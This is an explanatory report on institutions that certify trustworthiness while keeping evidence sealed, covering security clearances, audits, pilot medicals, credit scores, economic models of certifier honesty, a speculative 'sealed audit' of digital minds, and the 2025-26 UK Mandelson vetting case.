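# Institutions that certify trustworthiness while keeping the evidence sealed

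## What does it mean to certify someone while keeping the evidence sealed?

Some institutions examine a person or a firm and then tell everyone else only the conclusion. In the US, for example, a doctor examines a pilot, asks about illnesses, drugs and past treatment, and sends the results to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An airline that asks the FAA about that pilot learns only that the pilot holds a medical certificate and which class it is. Under the FAA's *Guide for Aviation Medical Examiners*, the agency may release medical details only with the pilot's written permission, on a court's order, during litigation over the certificate itself, or to investigators after an accident.

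Security clearances, financial audits and credit scores follow roughly the same pattern, and lawyers and clergy follow a stranger version. These institutions are old enough to have a record of mistakes, conflicts of interest, leaks and abuse. That record bears on whether an examiner could read a digital mind, meaning a mind that runs as software, and report only whether others can trust it. Nobody has had to settle that question yet.

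### Terms

In this report's terms, the pilot is the *subject*, meaning the person, firm or mind being judged. The doctor and the regulator together are the *certifier*, the trusted party that sees the evidence and gives the verdict. The *verdict* is the short result the certifier releases, such as pass or fail, a grade or a score. The airline is the *relying party*, because it acts on the verdict without seeing the evidence. The *sealed evidence* is whatever the certifier saw and may not pass on.

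A *false pass* is a favourable verdict on a subject who should have failed, such as a certificate for a pilot with a dangerous heart condition. A *false fail* is the reverse, such as grounding a healthy pilot. *Capture* occurs when a certifier bends its verdicts to suit whoever pays, appoints or can punish it. For example, a doctor who depends on pilots' fees has some reason to be lenient with pilots. *Leakage* is the escape of sealed evidence through theft, carelessness or use for another purpose, as when a medical file that a regulator collected for licensing is used in a divorce case.

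Evidence that is sealed from some people is always visible to others. In Europe, under the rules in *MED.A.001 Competent authority* from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), the examining doctor tells the pilot whether the result is "fit", "unfit" or "referred", explains any conditions, and should advise on treatment if the examination finds a threat to the pilot's future fitness. The doctor also sends the detailed results to a medical assessor at the licensing authority, so a small group shares the evidence. In security clearances, some evidence can be sealed even from the person being investigated. People may ask for their own investigation file, but ClearanceJobs (2017), a news site for workers with clearances, lists items that US agencies never include in it, such as lie-detector records and confidential information about a spouse or other third parties.

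### Five institutions

A security clearance is a government's decision that someone may see classified information. Investigators gather records and interview the subject and people who know them, and an official called an adjudicator weighs the results. A private contractor starts the process for its employees but cannot grant, deny or revoke their clearances, according to the *FAQs* of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles most US background investigations.

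In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm tests a company's accounts and publishes an opinion on them. A clean opinion states that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's financial position. That wording comes from *AS 3101*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies. Investors can read the accounts and the opinion, but not the invoices and contracts the auditor looked at.

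Medical fitness certificates cover pilots, drivers, seafarers and others whose sudden illness could hurt someone else. According to the FAA guide, an American pilot's examiner can issue a certificate, deny it or defer the decision. European examiners can also attach a limitation, which is a condition the pilot must obey when flying. A limitation may reveal a little of the medical file. For example, a requirement to wear glasses shows that the pilot's eyesight needs correcting.

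A credit score estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. A credit bureau collects a record of loans, card balances and missed payments, and a formula turns the record into the score. Credit scores are the loosest fit of the five because a lender with a lawful reason can usually buy the underlying report as well, which leaves mostly the formula sealed.

Confidants, such as lawyers and clergy, hear things that people tell nobody else. Normally they report none of it.

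| | Security clearance | Financial audit | Pilot's medical certificate | Credit score | Lawyers and clergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the certifier sees | Interviews; criminal, financial and medical records; sometimes a lie-detector test | A sample of the records behind the accounts | A physical examination, tests, medical history | Loans, balances, missed payments | Whatever the client or penitent tells them |
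| How much it reports | Eligible or not, and at what level | An opinion, often with notes on the hardest judgements | The certificate and its class; in Europe, any limitation | A number, often with the report attached | Normally nothing |
| Who pays | The government | The company under audit | Usually the pilot | Usually the lender | The client; for clergy, usually nobody |
| Who can appeal | US: the subject. UK: existing staff and contractors | No formal appeal, but the company can change auditors | The pilot | The borrower can dispute errors in the file | There is no verdict to appeal |
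| What breaks the seal | Court cases, police inquiries and many other official uses | Client consent, subpoenas, regulators' inspections | Consent, court orders, litigation over the certificate, accident inquiries | Sale to a lender with a lawful reason; court orders | Client consent and narrow exceptions for lawyers; nothing, for a Catholic confession |
| How long the file lasts | US: 16 or 25 years. UK: normally 15 years after the clearance ends | US: 7 years | Europe: at least 10 years | US: 7 years for most bad marks | Lawyers' rules vary, and the duty of silence outlasts the case; confession leaves no file |

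An American security clearance file is tightly sealed from the employer but only loosely sealed within the government. A contractor learns the status of its employee's application. But the Department of Defense's public notice covering these files, *Personnel Vetting Records System* (2018), lists 33 "routine uses" for which the department may share records with outsiders, including law enforcement, immigration decisions, unemployment claims and the search for missing people after a disaster.

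Britain describes narrower grounds for disclosing vetting information. According to its privacy page, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, UK Security Vetting may share relevant information with a subject's line managers in a small number of cases, and only if the subject agrees. The page calls disclosure in court proceedings a "remote possibility". The separate Security Vetting Appeals Panel can also disclose information that points to a serious undetected crime or to someone at risk of harm.

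An appeal can also be weaker than the word suggests. The Security Vetting Appeals Panel's advice does not bind the department that refused the clearance, and job candidates cannot use the panel at all, according to its *About us* page.

Audits have an odd payment arrangement, because the U.S. Code requires a listed company to fund its own auditor, at a level set by a committee of the company's board. Under *15 USC 78j1*, an auditor who finds an illegal act that materially affects the accounts must also report it to the full board if the company's leaders fail to put it right and that failure is serious enough to justify a non-standard audit report or the auditor's resignation. The board then has one business day to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator.

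How long an American clearance file is kept depends on what the investigators found. Under the National Archives' *Request for Records Disposition Authority*, which the US archivist approved in 2020, the agency destroys an ordinary file 16 years after the case closes. It keeps a file that contains "potentially actionable issues" for 25 years, so the files most likely to embarrass someone last longest.

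### Confidants as a limiting case

Lawyers and clergy hear confidential evidence about people but ordinarily don't tell outsiders whether those people are trustworthy. A bank can't call a borrower's lawyer to find out whether the borrower is honest, for example. The law often protects this silence with a *privilege*, a legal right to keep what someone told a confidant out of court.

Yet lawyers sometimes do give a verdict. Someone selling land may ask a lawyer to write an opinion letter assuring the buyer that the seller owns it, and borrowers ask for similar letters to show to lenders. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 2.3 Evaluation for Use by Third Persons*, the buyer receives the opinion, but the lawyer's usual duty of confidentiality still covers the information behind it. The letter should describe any limits on the lawyer's work that matter to the conclusion, such as a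 source the lawyer couldn't use or a shortage of time. The lawyer may never knowingly state a material falsehood.

It also matters who hired the lawyer. A lawyer working for the seller owes the seller loyalty and confidentiality, but a lawyer the buyer hires to examine the seller's title owes the seller neither, even though both might read the same deeds. The official comment on the Minnesota rule therefore calls for the hiring party's identity to be clear to both the person under examination and whoever receives the results.

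When an opinion is likely to do the client real harm, the lawyer needs the client's informed consent before giving it. Presumably few clients agree, so the letters that reach buyers will lean favourable, and a missing letter may hint at a problem. A lawyer who withdraws from a case can give a similar hint without stating the reason. Unfavourable results are harder to hide in European pilot medicals, because the EASA rules require an examiner to notify the licensing authority if an applicant pulls out at any stage. A pilot therefore can't abandon an examination that is going badly and start again with another doctor without the authority knowing.

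### Why keep the evidence sealed?

Privacy is the obvious reason to keep the evidence sealed. American security clearance records can include mental health history, tax returns, foreign friendships, lie-detector charts and, for some people, the keystrokes they typed on a government network. They also include details about relatives who never applied for a clearance. An employer deciding whom to put on a classified project needs to know whether a person is eligible, but needs hardly any of these details.

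A seal may also get the certifier better evidence, because people are more open when they expect confidentiality. In a leaflet for medical examiners, EASA tells them to encourage applicants to be open about themselves and to emphasise that the examination is strictly confidential. A pilot who expects the airline to hear about a bout of depression has a good reason not to mention it. Lawyers rely on confidentiality for the same reason, since a client who fears exposure may leave out a fact that the defence depends on.

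The candour of the people interviewed also needs protecting, because a neighbour or former colleague may tell an investigator things they would never say to the subject's face. According to ClearanceJobs, subjects who obtain their files usually see who said what about them, unless the person interviewed specifically asked for confidentiality.

For firms, the worry is more often trade secrets. An auditor may see prices, customer lists and unannounced deals that a competitor would like to know about. The Tax Adviser, a journal for accountants, explains that the American profession's rule requires an accountant to get the client's specific consent before giving confidential information to a third party, with exceptions such as a valid subpoena. The audit standard is meant to keep this protection while giving investors a bit more than a "pass". Auditors of most listed companies must describe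 any "critical audit matters", which are material issues that called for especially difficult judgement. But the PCAOB does not expect them to reveal non-public information about the company unless they cannot explain the matter without it.

When the evidence is sealed, the relying party cannot check the reasoning behind a certification. In a clearance decision, as DCSA describes it, an adjudicator weighs all the reliable information about a person, favourable and unfavourable, to decide whether that person is an "acceptable security risk". One applicant may pass easily and another only narrowly, after a long argument about gambling debts. Their employers see the same result, and neither can tell whether the investigator was thorough.

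Institutions differ in how much of their reasoning they preserve for later review. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires auditors to keep working papers that an experienced auditor with no connection to the job could follow, including any significant findings that contradict the final conclusion. Inspectors can see these papers, but investors never do. The clearance system keeps its master file for many years, but the National Archives schedule calls for field offices to destroy any of the investigators' original notes they hold 30 days after the investigation closes. Someone who reopens the case later can read the investigator's report but will probably have no way to check it against those notes.

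### Why the question arises for digital minds

When the subject is a person, the certifier works from indirect evidence. Background investigators look at debts, travel and what the neighbours say, and infer loyalty from them. A digital mind might be different, because someone could in principle copy it, pause it and inspect the internal states that produce its behaviour. If the science were good enough, an examiner might be able to see whether the mind means to keep a promise or is only saying so. It is very uncertain whether the science will get that far, but if it did, examiners would have a kind of evidence that no certifier of human beings has ever had.

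If it does become possible to read a digital mind's intentions, the simplest way for that mind to prove itself would be to let everyone read it. But this would also expose its memories, things people had told it in confidence, the lowest price it would accept in a negotiation, and perhaps the trade secrets of the company that built it. A hostile reader could also look for ways to manipulate it. And a copy complete enough to read may well be complete enough to run, so whoever received the evidence might end up holding the mind itself, whereas someone who receives a pilot's medical file gets only information about the pilot.

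A *sealed audit of a mind* would avoid this problem. An examiner would study the mind's internal states and release only a verdict. The mind would be the subject and the examiner would be the certifier. The relying party might be a bank about to let the mind control the bank's payments, or another digital mind about to make a deal with it. The verdict could be as broad as "trustworthy" or as narrow as "has no plan to break this agreement", and the narrow verdict seems easier to establish.

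No such audit exists yet for minds, because nobody can read one completely enough to vouch for it. People still disagree about whether any present AI system has a mind at all. Outside auditors do examine AI companies and their models, sometimes under confidentiality terms, but they don't come close to reading a whole mind and reporting one word about it.

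## Why would anyone believe a verdict they cannot check?

A bank that gets a favourable verdict on a borrower, but none of the evidence, has two reasons to doubt it. The verdict may contain little information, and someone may have paid the certifier to give it. Economists have built simple mathematical models of both problems, mostly about sellers who buy certificates to show to buyers. In these models the seller is the subject and the buyer is the relying party.

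### The problem a certifier solves

The standard starting point is the used-car market in *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970). An owner knows whether a used car is any good, but a buyer can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who tend to keep them. The average car on sale then gets worse, and the price falls.

In Akerlof's numerical example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values the same car at one and a half times its quality, so every sale could benefit both sides. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 1/2 and is worth 3/4 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. The same thing happens at any other price, because the average car on offer is worth at most three quarters of the price to a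 buyer, so nobody trades.

If sellers have no use for the goods themselves, they sell even when the price is below what the goods are worth, and the damage is milder. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and buyers pay whatever quality they expect, so they pay 1/2 for everything. A seller whose product is worth 0.9 gets 0.4 less than that and would pay someone to prove what it is worth, so a certifier can make money.

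### Selling an empty certificate

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, found that in a range of markets, a monopoly certifier maximizes its profit by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard.

In the market where quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and sellers know their own quality, the certifier could measure quality perfectly and for free. Instead, it announces that a certificate costs 1/2 and that it will reveal only who has bought one.

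1. Buyers assume the worst about any seller without a certificate and offer nothing.
2. If all the sellers buy certificates, certified goods are simply the whole market. Their average quality is 1/2, so buyers pay 1/2.
3. Each seller collects 1/2 from the buyer and has paid 1/2 to the certifier. That leaves zero, which is also what a seller without a certificate would get, so nobody gains by refusing. (A fee slightly below 1/2 would make buying the certificate strictly better.)

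Before the certifier arrived, sellers kept 1/2 each. Now the certifier takes all of it, and buyers know no more than they did before. Yet buyers are right to suspect uncertified goods. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) works through a similar case and points out that the only seller who goes uncertified is one with the lowest possible quality.

Exact reports would earn the certifier much less, because low-quality sellers won't pay a flat fee to have their low quality announced. The most profitable fee would be 1/4, which only the better half of sellers would pay. That brings in 1/8 per seller in the market, a quarter of what the empty certificate earns. So even if every seller pays for a certificate, that is poor evidence that it is informative.

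The result rests on strong assumptions. Buyers must assume that uncertified goods are worse than average. If they treated them as average, they would pay 1/2 for them and nobody would need the empty certificate. The certifier must also have no competitors, since Lizzeri shows that competition can lead to full disclosure. Finally, the fee must be flat. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification*, show that a certifier who can charge according to the result earns the same maximum profit while revealing everything. In the example, it would charge each seller the full value of the product, so a seller whose product is worth 0.9 would pay 0.9. Sellers would still end up with nothing, but buyers would learn what each product is worth. This is awkward for regulators, who have favoured flat fees for credit rating agencies because fees that depend on the rating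 tempt an agency to inflate it.

Lizzeri's model also treats quality as fixed. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) lets sellers choose their quality and finds that a certifier gives them a reason to improve it, though it stays below the level it would reach if buyers could observe it directly.

Celik and Strausz change two other assumptions. Their sellers have only a partial idea of their product's quality, and their buyers use what they learn to decide how much to buy. The certifier does best by getting sellers to reveal everything they privately know while limiting new tests. In the paper's running example, it does no testing and sells the same blank certificate publicly at many prices. Buyers infer a seller's confidence from the price paid. A seller who is 90% sure of having a high-quality product pays 0.81, and one who is 50% sure pays 0.25. This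 seems fragile because each price exactly equals what the seller gets back for it, so sellers gain nothing by choosing honestly.

### What keeps a certifier honest?

Lizzeri's certifier may be unhelpful, but it never lies. In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004) asks when a certifier would refuse a bribe.

In this model a new seller arrives each period, with quality again spread evenly from 0 to 1. The certifier offers an exact and honest report for a fee, but it can also secretly offer the seller a top-quality certificate in exchange for a bribe. Buyers discover the real quality when they use the product. After one false certificate they never trust the certifier again, so it loses all future business.

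The certifier is most tempted to lie for sellers who wouldn't want an honest report. With a fee of 0.25, sellers whose quality is below 0.5 don't apply, and their goods sell for their average quality, 0.25. A false top certificate would let one of these sellers charge 1, so the seller would pay up to 0.75 for it. The certifier has to weigh that 0.75 today against all the fees it could earn later from honest reports.

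How the certifier compares them depends on its *discount factor* (δ), which measures how much it values money next period relative to money now. With δ = 0.9, a payment of 100 next year is worth 90 today. The table applies Strausz's condition, assuming inspections cost nothing and a bribe is worth its full value to the certifier. In the last row, two certifiers split the same market evenly.

| Fee | Number of certifiers | Largest bribe on offer | Honest profit per period, each | Lowest δ at which honesty pays |
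|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.080 | 0.918 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.857 |
| 0.29 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.122 | 0.854 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.923 |

A certifier that charges low fees has less to lose, so it has to be more patient to stay honest. Staying honest is easiest at a fee slightly above 0.25, which is the fee that would earn a monopolist the most. A higher fee means that fewer and better goods are certified, which raises the price of uncertified goods and makes a false certificate worth less to a bad seller. The difference is tiny in this example, but it goes against the intuition that an expensive certifier is just exploiting its position.

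Splitting the market halves each certifier's future income without reducing the bribe on offer. A single certifier can therefore stay honest at a lower fee than two can, and Strausz finds that price competition tends to leave only one. (One certifier for every digital mind would carry dangers of its own.)

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law that separated auditing from consulting after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, was meant to remove a source of capture. Strausz concludes that it also reduced the future income an auditor would lose by being dishonest. I don't think the model shows which effect is bigger, because consulting contracts can also work as bribes.

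### How the seal weakens reputation

Strausz's buyers always find out about a false certificate. Relying parties often won't, and a simplified version of the condition shows how much this matters. It is only an illustration. Suppose a certifier earns a profit of π each period from honest work, and a false verdict has a chance p of being exposed, which would end its business. Its future profits are worth

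δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δπ/(1 − δ)

today. Taking a bribe puts that sum at risk with probability p, so the certifier does better to refuse any bribe below

pδπ/(1 − δ).

With π = 10 and δ = 0.9, future profits are worth 90. If exposure is certain, the certifier refuses any offer below 90. If the probability of exposure, p, is 0.05, the limit drops to 4.5, less than half of one period's honest profit. To bring the limit back to 90 through higher fees alone, the certifier would have to earn 200 a period instead of 10.

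Sealing the evidence lowers p, the probability that a false pass is exposed. Exposure usually requires the subject to fail visibly and someone to establish that the certifier should have foreseen it. Suppose one false pass in five ends in a visible failure, and someone establishes what went wrong in one in four of those failures. Then p is 0.05. A lender whose borrower defaults may have relied on a corrupt certifier, a careless one, or an honest one who was unlucky, and the evidence that would distinguish these cases is in the sealed file. This is a good reason to let somebody open the file, as the PCAOB's inspectors can with audit papers.

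Sealing the evidence may also hurt honest certifiers. If relying parties can't tell bad luck from bribery, they will sometimes abandon a certifier who did nothing wrong, which makes a reputation for honesty less valuable.

The risk of exposure also depends on the economy. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models rating agencies that lose their reputation only if an investment they rated highly defaults. An agency inflates its ratings when the fee is larger than the expected loss from a damaged reputation. This is more likely in a boom, when few investments default and more investors take ratings at face value. Even this model overstates how easily lies are detected, since it assumes that investors can tell after a default whether the agency lied.

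### Shopping for a verdict

If subjects can try several certifiers and show only the result they like, having more certifiers can make verdicts less reliable, even if all of them are honest. Competition therefore may not solve the problem of a certifier who reveals too little.

Suppose an honest examiner wrongly passes one untrustworthy subject in ten. An untrustworthy subject who visits five such examiners, whose mistakes are independent, will get at least one pass about 41% of the time. A relying party who sees that pass but doesn't know about the other visits will trust it far too much.

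In Bolton and colleagues' model, the company issuing an investment sees the proposed rating before deciding whether to pay for it and have it published. Some investors understand this and discount the ratings they see. Others, such as fund managers whose pay barely depends on the investment's return, take the rating at face value. With enough of these trusting investors, two honest agencies produce a worse overall outcome than one honest agency, because the issuer has more chances to find a rating that misleads them. Two honest agencies still produce a better outcome than a single agency that inflates its ratings.

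Shopping for ratings gets worse as the thing being rated gets harder to judge. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) assume that every agency's forecast is unbiased, and argue that shopping suddenly became a problem after decades of issuer-paid ratings because assets became more complex. If three agencies score a simple bond at 69, 70 and 71, the issuer gains one point over the average by picking the best score. If they score a complex bond at 50, 70 and 90, the issuer gains twenty points, although the average is still 70.

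Bolton and colleagues look at two remedies. Issuers could pay before they know the rating, which removes the agency's reason to inflate it, and agencies could be required to publish every rating that an issuer pays for, which stops issuers from shopping for ratings. In the model, the two remedies together produce the best possible outcome. But an agency that has already been paid has little reason to do careful work, so someone has to supervise its methods.

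A certifier can fairly easily disclose that an examination took place, and how it ended, while keeping the evidence sealed. A European rule does part of this by requiring examiners to report pilots who abandon a medical. If failed attempts are sealed too, people who rely on the verdict cannot tell whether an applicant tried several examiners until one passed them.

### Pass or fail, or a precise score?

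If everyone has to take the examination and the certifier is honest, a precise score is at least as useful to a relying party as a pass or fail, because the relying party can apply its own pass mark to the score. A single pass mark suits some relying parties badly, since a bank handing over its payment system needs more assurance than a shop extending a month's credit.

The case for coarse verdicts is stronger when subjects can choose not to apply. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014) consider a certifier whose only aim is to inform the public. Quality runs evenly from 0 to 1, and applying takes the subject some time and trouble. If that burden is 0.4 and the certifier reports exact scores, only subjects above 0.8 apply, and the public cannot tell the rest apart. If the certifier reports only whether a subject reaches 0.5, everyone above that mark applies, because a middling subject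 now shares a grade with the best ones. The public's average squared error in guessing quality falls from about 0.043 to 0.021.

An "honours" scheme does better still in this example. The certifier reports exact scores above 0.8, a plain pass between 0.4 and 0.8, and nothing below 0.4, and the error falls to about 0.011. But if applying costs only 0.1, nearly everyone applies, and exact scores do much better than a simple pass or fail.

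Real labels roughly fit this pattern. Among environmental labels in rich countries, Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only 5 of 174 voluntary ones gave exact or fairly fine grades, while all 5 mandatory ones did. The numbers are small, and governments may choose to regulate qualities that are easy to measure. The participation argument barely applies to pilots' medicals or security clearances, because people who want those jobs can't skip the examination, so the case for a one-word verdict there has to rest mostly on privacy.

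Vaguer verdicts can also make bribery less attractive. *Informational opacity and honest certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013) shows that a certifier can reduce what sellers will pay for a false certificate by making the certificates differ less in value. Suppose half of all products are worth 1 and half are worth nothing. With exact reports, a bad seller would pay up to 1 for the better certificate. If the certifier deliberately gives half of the good products the lower certificate, products with that certificate are worth 1/3 on average, and a bad seller would pay at most 2/3 to move up. Lizzeri's empty certificate is the extreme case, where there is only one verdict and so no reason to bribe the certifier for a better one.

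However, a pass mark gives sellers just below it a strong reason to lie. In the evenly spread market with a pass mark of 0.5, goods that pass sell for 0.75 and goods that fail sell for 0.25. A seller at 0.49 would therefore pay up to 0.5 for a lie that overstated its quality by 0.01. Buyers would struggle to detect the lie, since a product at 0.49 performs almost exactly like one at 0.5. With precise scores, the same lie would be worth only about 0.01.

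### What the models leave out

These models treat honesty as a business decision, which fits some certifiers badly. A government office that grants security clearances has no fees or customers to lose. In the simplified condition its π is zero, so this kind of reputation gives it no reason to refuse even a small bribe. Its officials' honesty must depend instead on salaries, careers, the law and their own standards.

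Strausz's model also rules out extortion, because a certifier can't issue a false report without the seller's help and a seller can always insist on an honest one. A real examiner might threaten to fail a subject falsely unless the subject pays, and a subject who can't see the file would find this hard to prove.

This calculation also leaves out criminal liability. If a corrupt certifier faces a penalty worth F on top of its lost business, the largest bribe it should refuse rises to p(δπ/(1 − δ) + F). A prison sentence can make F very large, which may be why the law can deter people whom the market wouldn't. But F is also multiplied by p, so a seal that hides false verdicts from customers weakens the threat of prosecution unless investigators can examine the sealed evidence.

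Professional ethics differs because an examiner who thinks lying is wrong has a reason not to lie even when nobody could ever find out. It is hard to say how far a relying party can count on that. Bolton and colleagues cite evidence that when rating agencies adjusted their own models' output for complex investments, they tended to raise the ratings.

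## Who hears the verdict of a security clearance, and who can overrule it?

No fees are at stake in security clearances, so outsiders have to rely on the procedures. Britain's procedures recently had an unusually public test. In January 2025 the Foreign Office cleared Peter Mandelson, a former cabinet minister, to serve as ambassador in Washington, although the vetting agency had recommended refusing him. Officials kept the evidence sealed, as they were supposed to, but they also withheld the recommendation from the Prime Minister for more than fourteen months.

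### How a clearance is made

In the United States, an applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use, arrests and some kinds of mental health treatment. Investigators then check the answers against records and, for higher-level clearances, also hold interviews. Some intelligence agencies add a lie-detector test, though scientists dispute its accuracy.

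An adjudicator then compares the file with thirteen written guidelines, on matters such as foreign influence, money, alcohol and the handling of protected information. Each guideline lists facts that count against an applicant and facts that lessen the concern. For example, large unpaid debts count against someone, but less so if an illness caused them and the person is now paying them off. The adjudicator must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security. Once someone has a clearance, automated checks continue for new arrests, debts and other warning signs.

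British vetting follows much the same steps. Developed Vetting (DV), the level for people who often handle top-secret material, involves detailed questionnaires, checks of criminal, financial and security records, and a long interview with a vetting officer, who also speaks to people who know the subject. Holders must renew their clearance periodically, and a department can follow up a particular concern in the meantime, which officials call "aftercare".

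UK Security Vetting (UKSV) carries out clearance checks for the whole government. Departments considered more than 170,000 cases at all clearance levels in 2017-18, according to the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending. The NAO's later report, *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting*, describes a pattern of missed targets and warns that delays could hold up national security work.

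At the end of a case, the vetting officer writes a brief assessment and ticks two boxes on a form. One gives the level of concern (low, moderate or high), and the other gives the outcome (approval, approval with risk management, or denial). The UK Government's *Publication regarding events surrounding the granting of Developed Vetting to Peter Mandelson* (2026) includes a blank copy of the form.

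Whether that outcome is final depends on the department. Catherine Little, the senior civil servant at the Cabinet Office, explained this in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 23 April. Some departments must accept UKSV's recommendation. In a "make recommendation" department, UKSV does the same work, but the department's own security team makes the decision. The Foreign Office acquired this status after the government began centralising vetting in 2017. Almost everyone who works there needs DV, and Little described the status as a practical way to handle the volume of vetting.

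Even senior officials disagree about which departments have this power. Oliver Robbins, who was the Foreign Office's top civil servant when it cleared Mandelson, told the Foreign Affairs Committee on 21 April that the Ministry of Defence was an obvious example (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Two days later, Little told the same committee that the Ministry of Defence did not have it.

### How the Foreign Office cleared Mandelson

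The order of events made it awkward to refuse Mandelson clearance. In November 2024 Simon Case, then head of the civil service, advised the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, that it was safest to clear any political appointee before announcing the name. Starmer announced Mandelson's appointment on 20 December without waiting for clearance. By the time Robbins took over at the Foreign Office on 20 January 2025, the King had approved the appointment and the US government had accepted it.

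Officials had questioned whether to vet Mandelson, since by convention members of the House of Lords don't need DV. Robbins heard on arrival that the Cabinet Office had thought vetting unnecessary and that the Foreign Office had insisted on it. The emails Little found suggest a milder exchange, in which the Foreign Office asked for advice and a Cabinet Office security official recommended vetting. *Letter from Interim Permanent Under-Secretary at the FCDO* (2026), on the parliamentary website Beyond the Vote, summarises the Foreign Office's later written answers to the committee. According to these, officials in both departments questioned the need for vetting before they settled the matter on 23 December. Before Mandelson had any clearance, the Foreign Office gave him an exemption that let him see information up to Secret level.

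UKSV moved the case to the front of its queue under a process limited to about 25 cases a year. On 28 January it sent the Foreign Office's security team a summary of about ten pages. The vetting officer had marked the case "high concern" and recommended "clearance denied or withdrawn", but had also called it a "very borderline case".

The security team thought the Foreign Office could manage the risks. It briefed the director of security, Ian Collard, who discussed the case with his line manager and then briefed Robbins on 29 January. Neither Collard nor Robbins read the summary. Robbins remembers hearing that the case was borderline, that UKSV was "leaning against" clearance, and that the risks did not relate to Mandelson's relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Foreign Office decided to grant clearance, with some measures to manage the risks, and recorded the decision the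 next day.

In September 2025 Starmer sacked Mandelson after emails showed that he had been closer to Epstein than previously known. Yvette Cooper, then Foreign Secretary, defended the vetting as standard and independent of ministers, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Foreign Secretary* (2025).

The recommendation might have stayed hidden if the House of Commons had not demanded the papers on 4 February 2026, using a motion called a Humble Address. In March Little, who ran the search, asked Robbins for UKSV's summary and any record of how the Foreign Office had reached its decision. He made clear that she would not get them, so she asked UKSV directly, a step she called very unusual. After reading the summary, she took legal and security advice for almost three weeks before telling Starmer, who sacked Robbins that week.

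| Who | How they learned of UKSV's recommendation | When |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Office security team | Received the written summary | 28 January 2025 |
| Ian Collard, director of security | Heard an oral briefing; read the summary months later | January 2025; September 2025 |
| Collard's line manager | Discussed the case with Collard | January 2025 |
| Oliver Robbins, head of the Foreign Office's civil service | Heard an oral briefing | 29 January 2025 |
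| Catherine Little, Cabinet Office | Read the summary | 25 March 2026 |
| Keir Starmer, Prime Minister | Heard it from Little | 14 April 2026 |
| The public | Read about the ticked boxes in The Guardian | 16 April 2026 |

### What did the Prime Minister need to know?

Starmer said that officials should have told him. He had chosen Mandelson personally and had to answer for the choice in Parliament. Baroness Smith of Basildon, speaking for the government in the House of Lords, called it "extraordinary" that nobody had passed on the recommendation (Parallel Parliament, *Security Vetting Debate*, 2026). The UK Government's note of the meeting on 14 April shows that Starmer hadn't known that a department could clear someone against UKSV's advice. His officials wanted to find out whether ministers had inadvertently misled Parliament by relying on incorrect assurances about the process.

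Robbins thought this was a misunderstanding of the system. In his account, UKSV only advises, so it had not failed Mandelson and the Foreign Office had not overruled it. The Foreign Office's decision was the verdict, and ministers were entitled to hear only that. People who go through vetting share private matters on the understanding that only the vetting staff and the security team deciding the case will know. Robbins argued that it would be a breach of trust for a distant manager to tell a minister that someone's case had been "a bit of a tricky one".

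Past practice also supported Robbins. Two former foreign secretaries, David Lammy and William Hague, had said publicly that nobody ever discussed vetting issues with them as ministers. Robbins recalled that after Mandelson was sacked, the Prime Minister's own office had wanted the Foreign Office to stress that ministers had learned only the outcome. A committee member raised the case of Maurice Oldfield, a former head of MI6. In 1987 Margaret Thatcher had told Parliament that Oldfield had lost his clearance. Robbins replied that Thatcher had presumably heard a final outcome, which was allowed.

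The argument from trust is strongest for what Mandelson told his vetting officer, and weaker for the officer's recommendation. A recommendation to refuse clearance still reveals something, because whoever hears it will start guessing at the reasons. That is a good reason to keep it from the managers of the thousands of ordinary Foreign Office staff with DV, but a weaker reason to keep it from a Prime Minister who personally chose the candidate. Little also limited what she disclosed. She told Starmer that the document existed, what it recommended, and how the Foreign Office could still have granted clearance.

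Another reason to keep ministers away from vetting is that a Prime Minister who knows a refusal is coming can pressure the people making the decision. Telling the Prime Minister only after the decision would avoid most of that danger and still leave time to reconsider the appointment.

A minister who is told only that a clearance was "granted" also can't tell whether it was granted against advice. Suppose the Foreign Office grants 1,000 clearances a year, 12 of them against a recommendation to refuse. The minister would put the chance of an override at about 1% and would have no particular reason to ask. Starmer had even less reason to ask, because he didn't know overrides were possible.

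### How secrecy spread from the evidence to the verdict

Robbins described vetting as a "hermetically sealed box". The confidentiality was meant to protect what subjects confide and what investigators find out about them, but officials came to treat UKSV's recommendation as confidential too.

The reasons for departing from the recommendation then became secret too. Nobody took a formal note of Collard's meeting with Robbins, and Robbins said it would have been wrong to record the details at the level of classification available. Collard emailed his line manager and copied in Robbins's private secretary. Little, who has read the email, said it sets out the decision and some of the measures for managing the risks, but not the risks themselves. She could see why, since vetting details don't belong in an ordinary email system. But a reader of the email can't tell whether the measures matched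 the risks.

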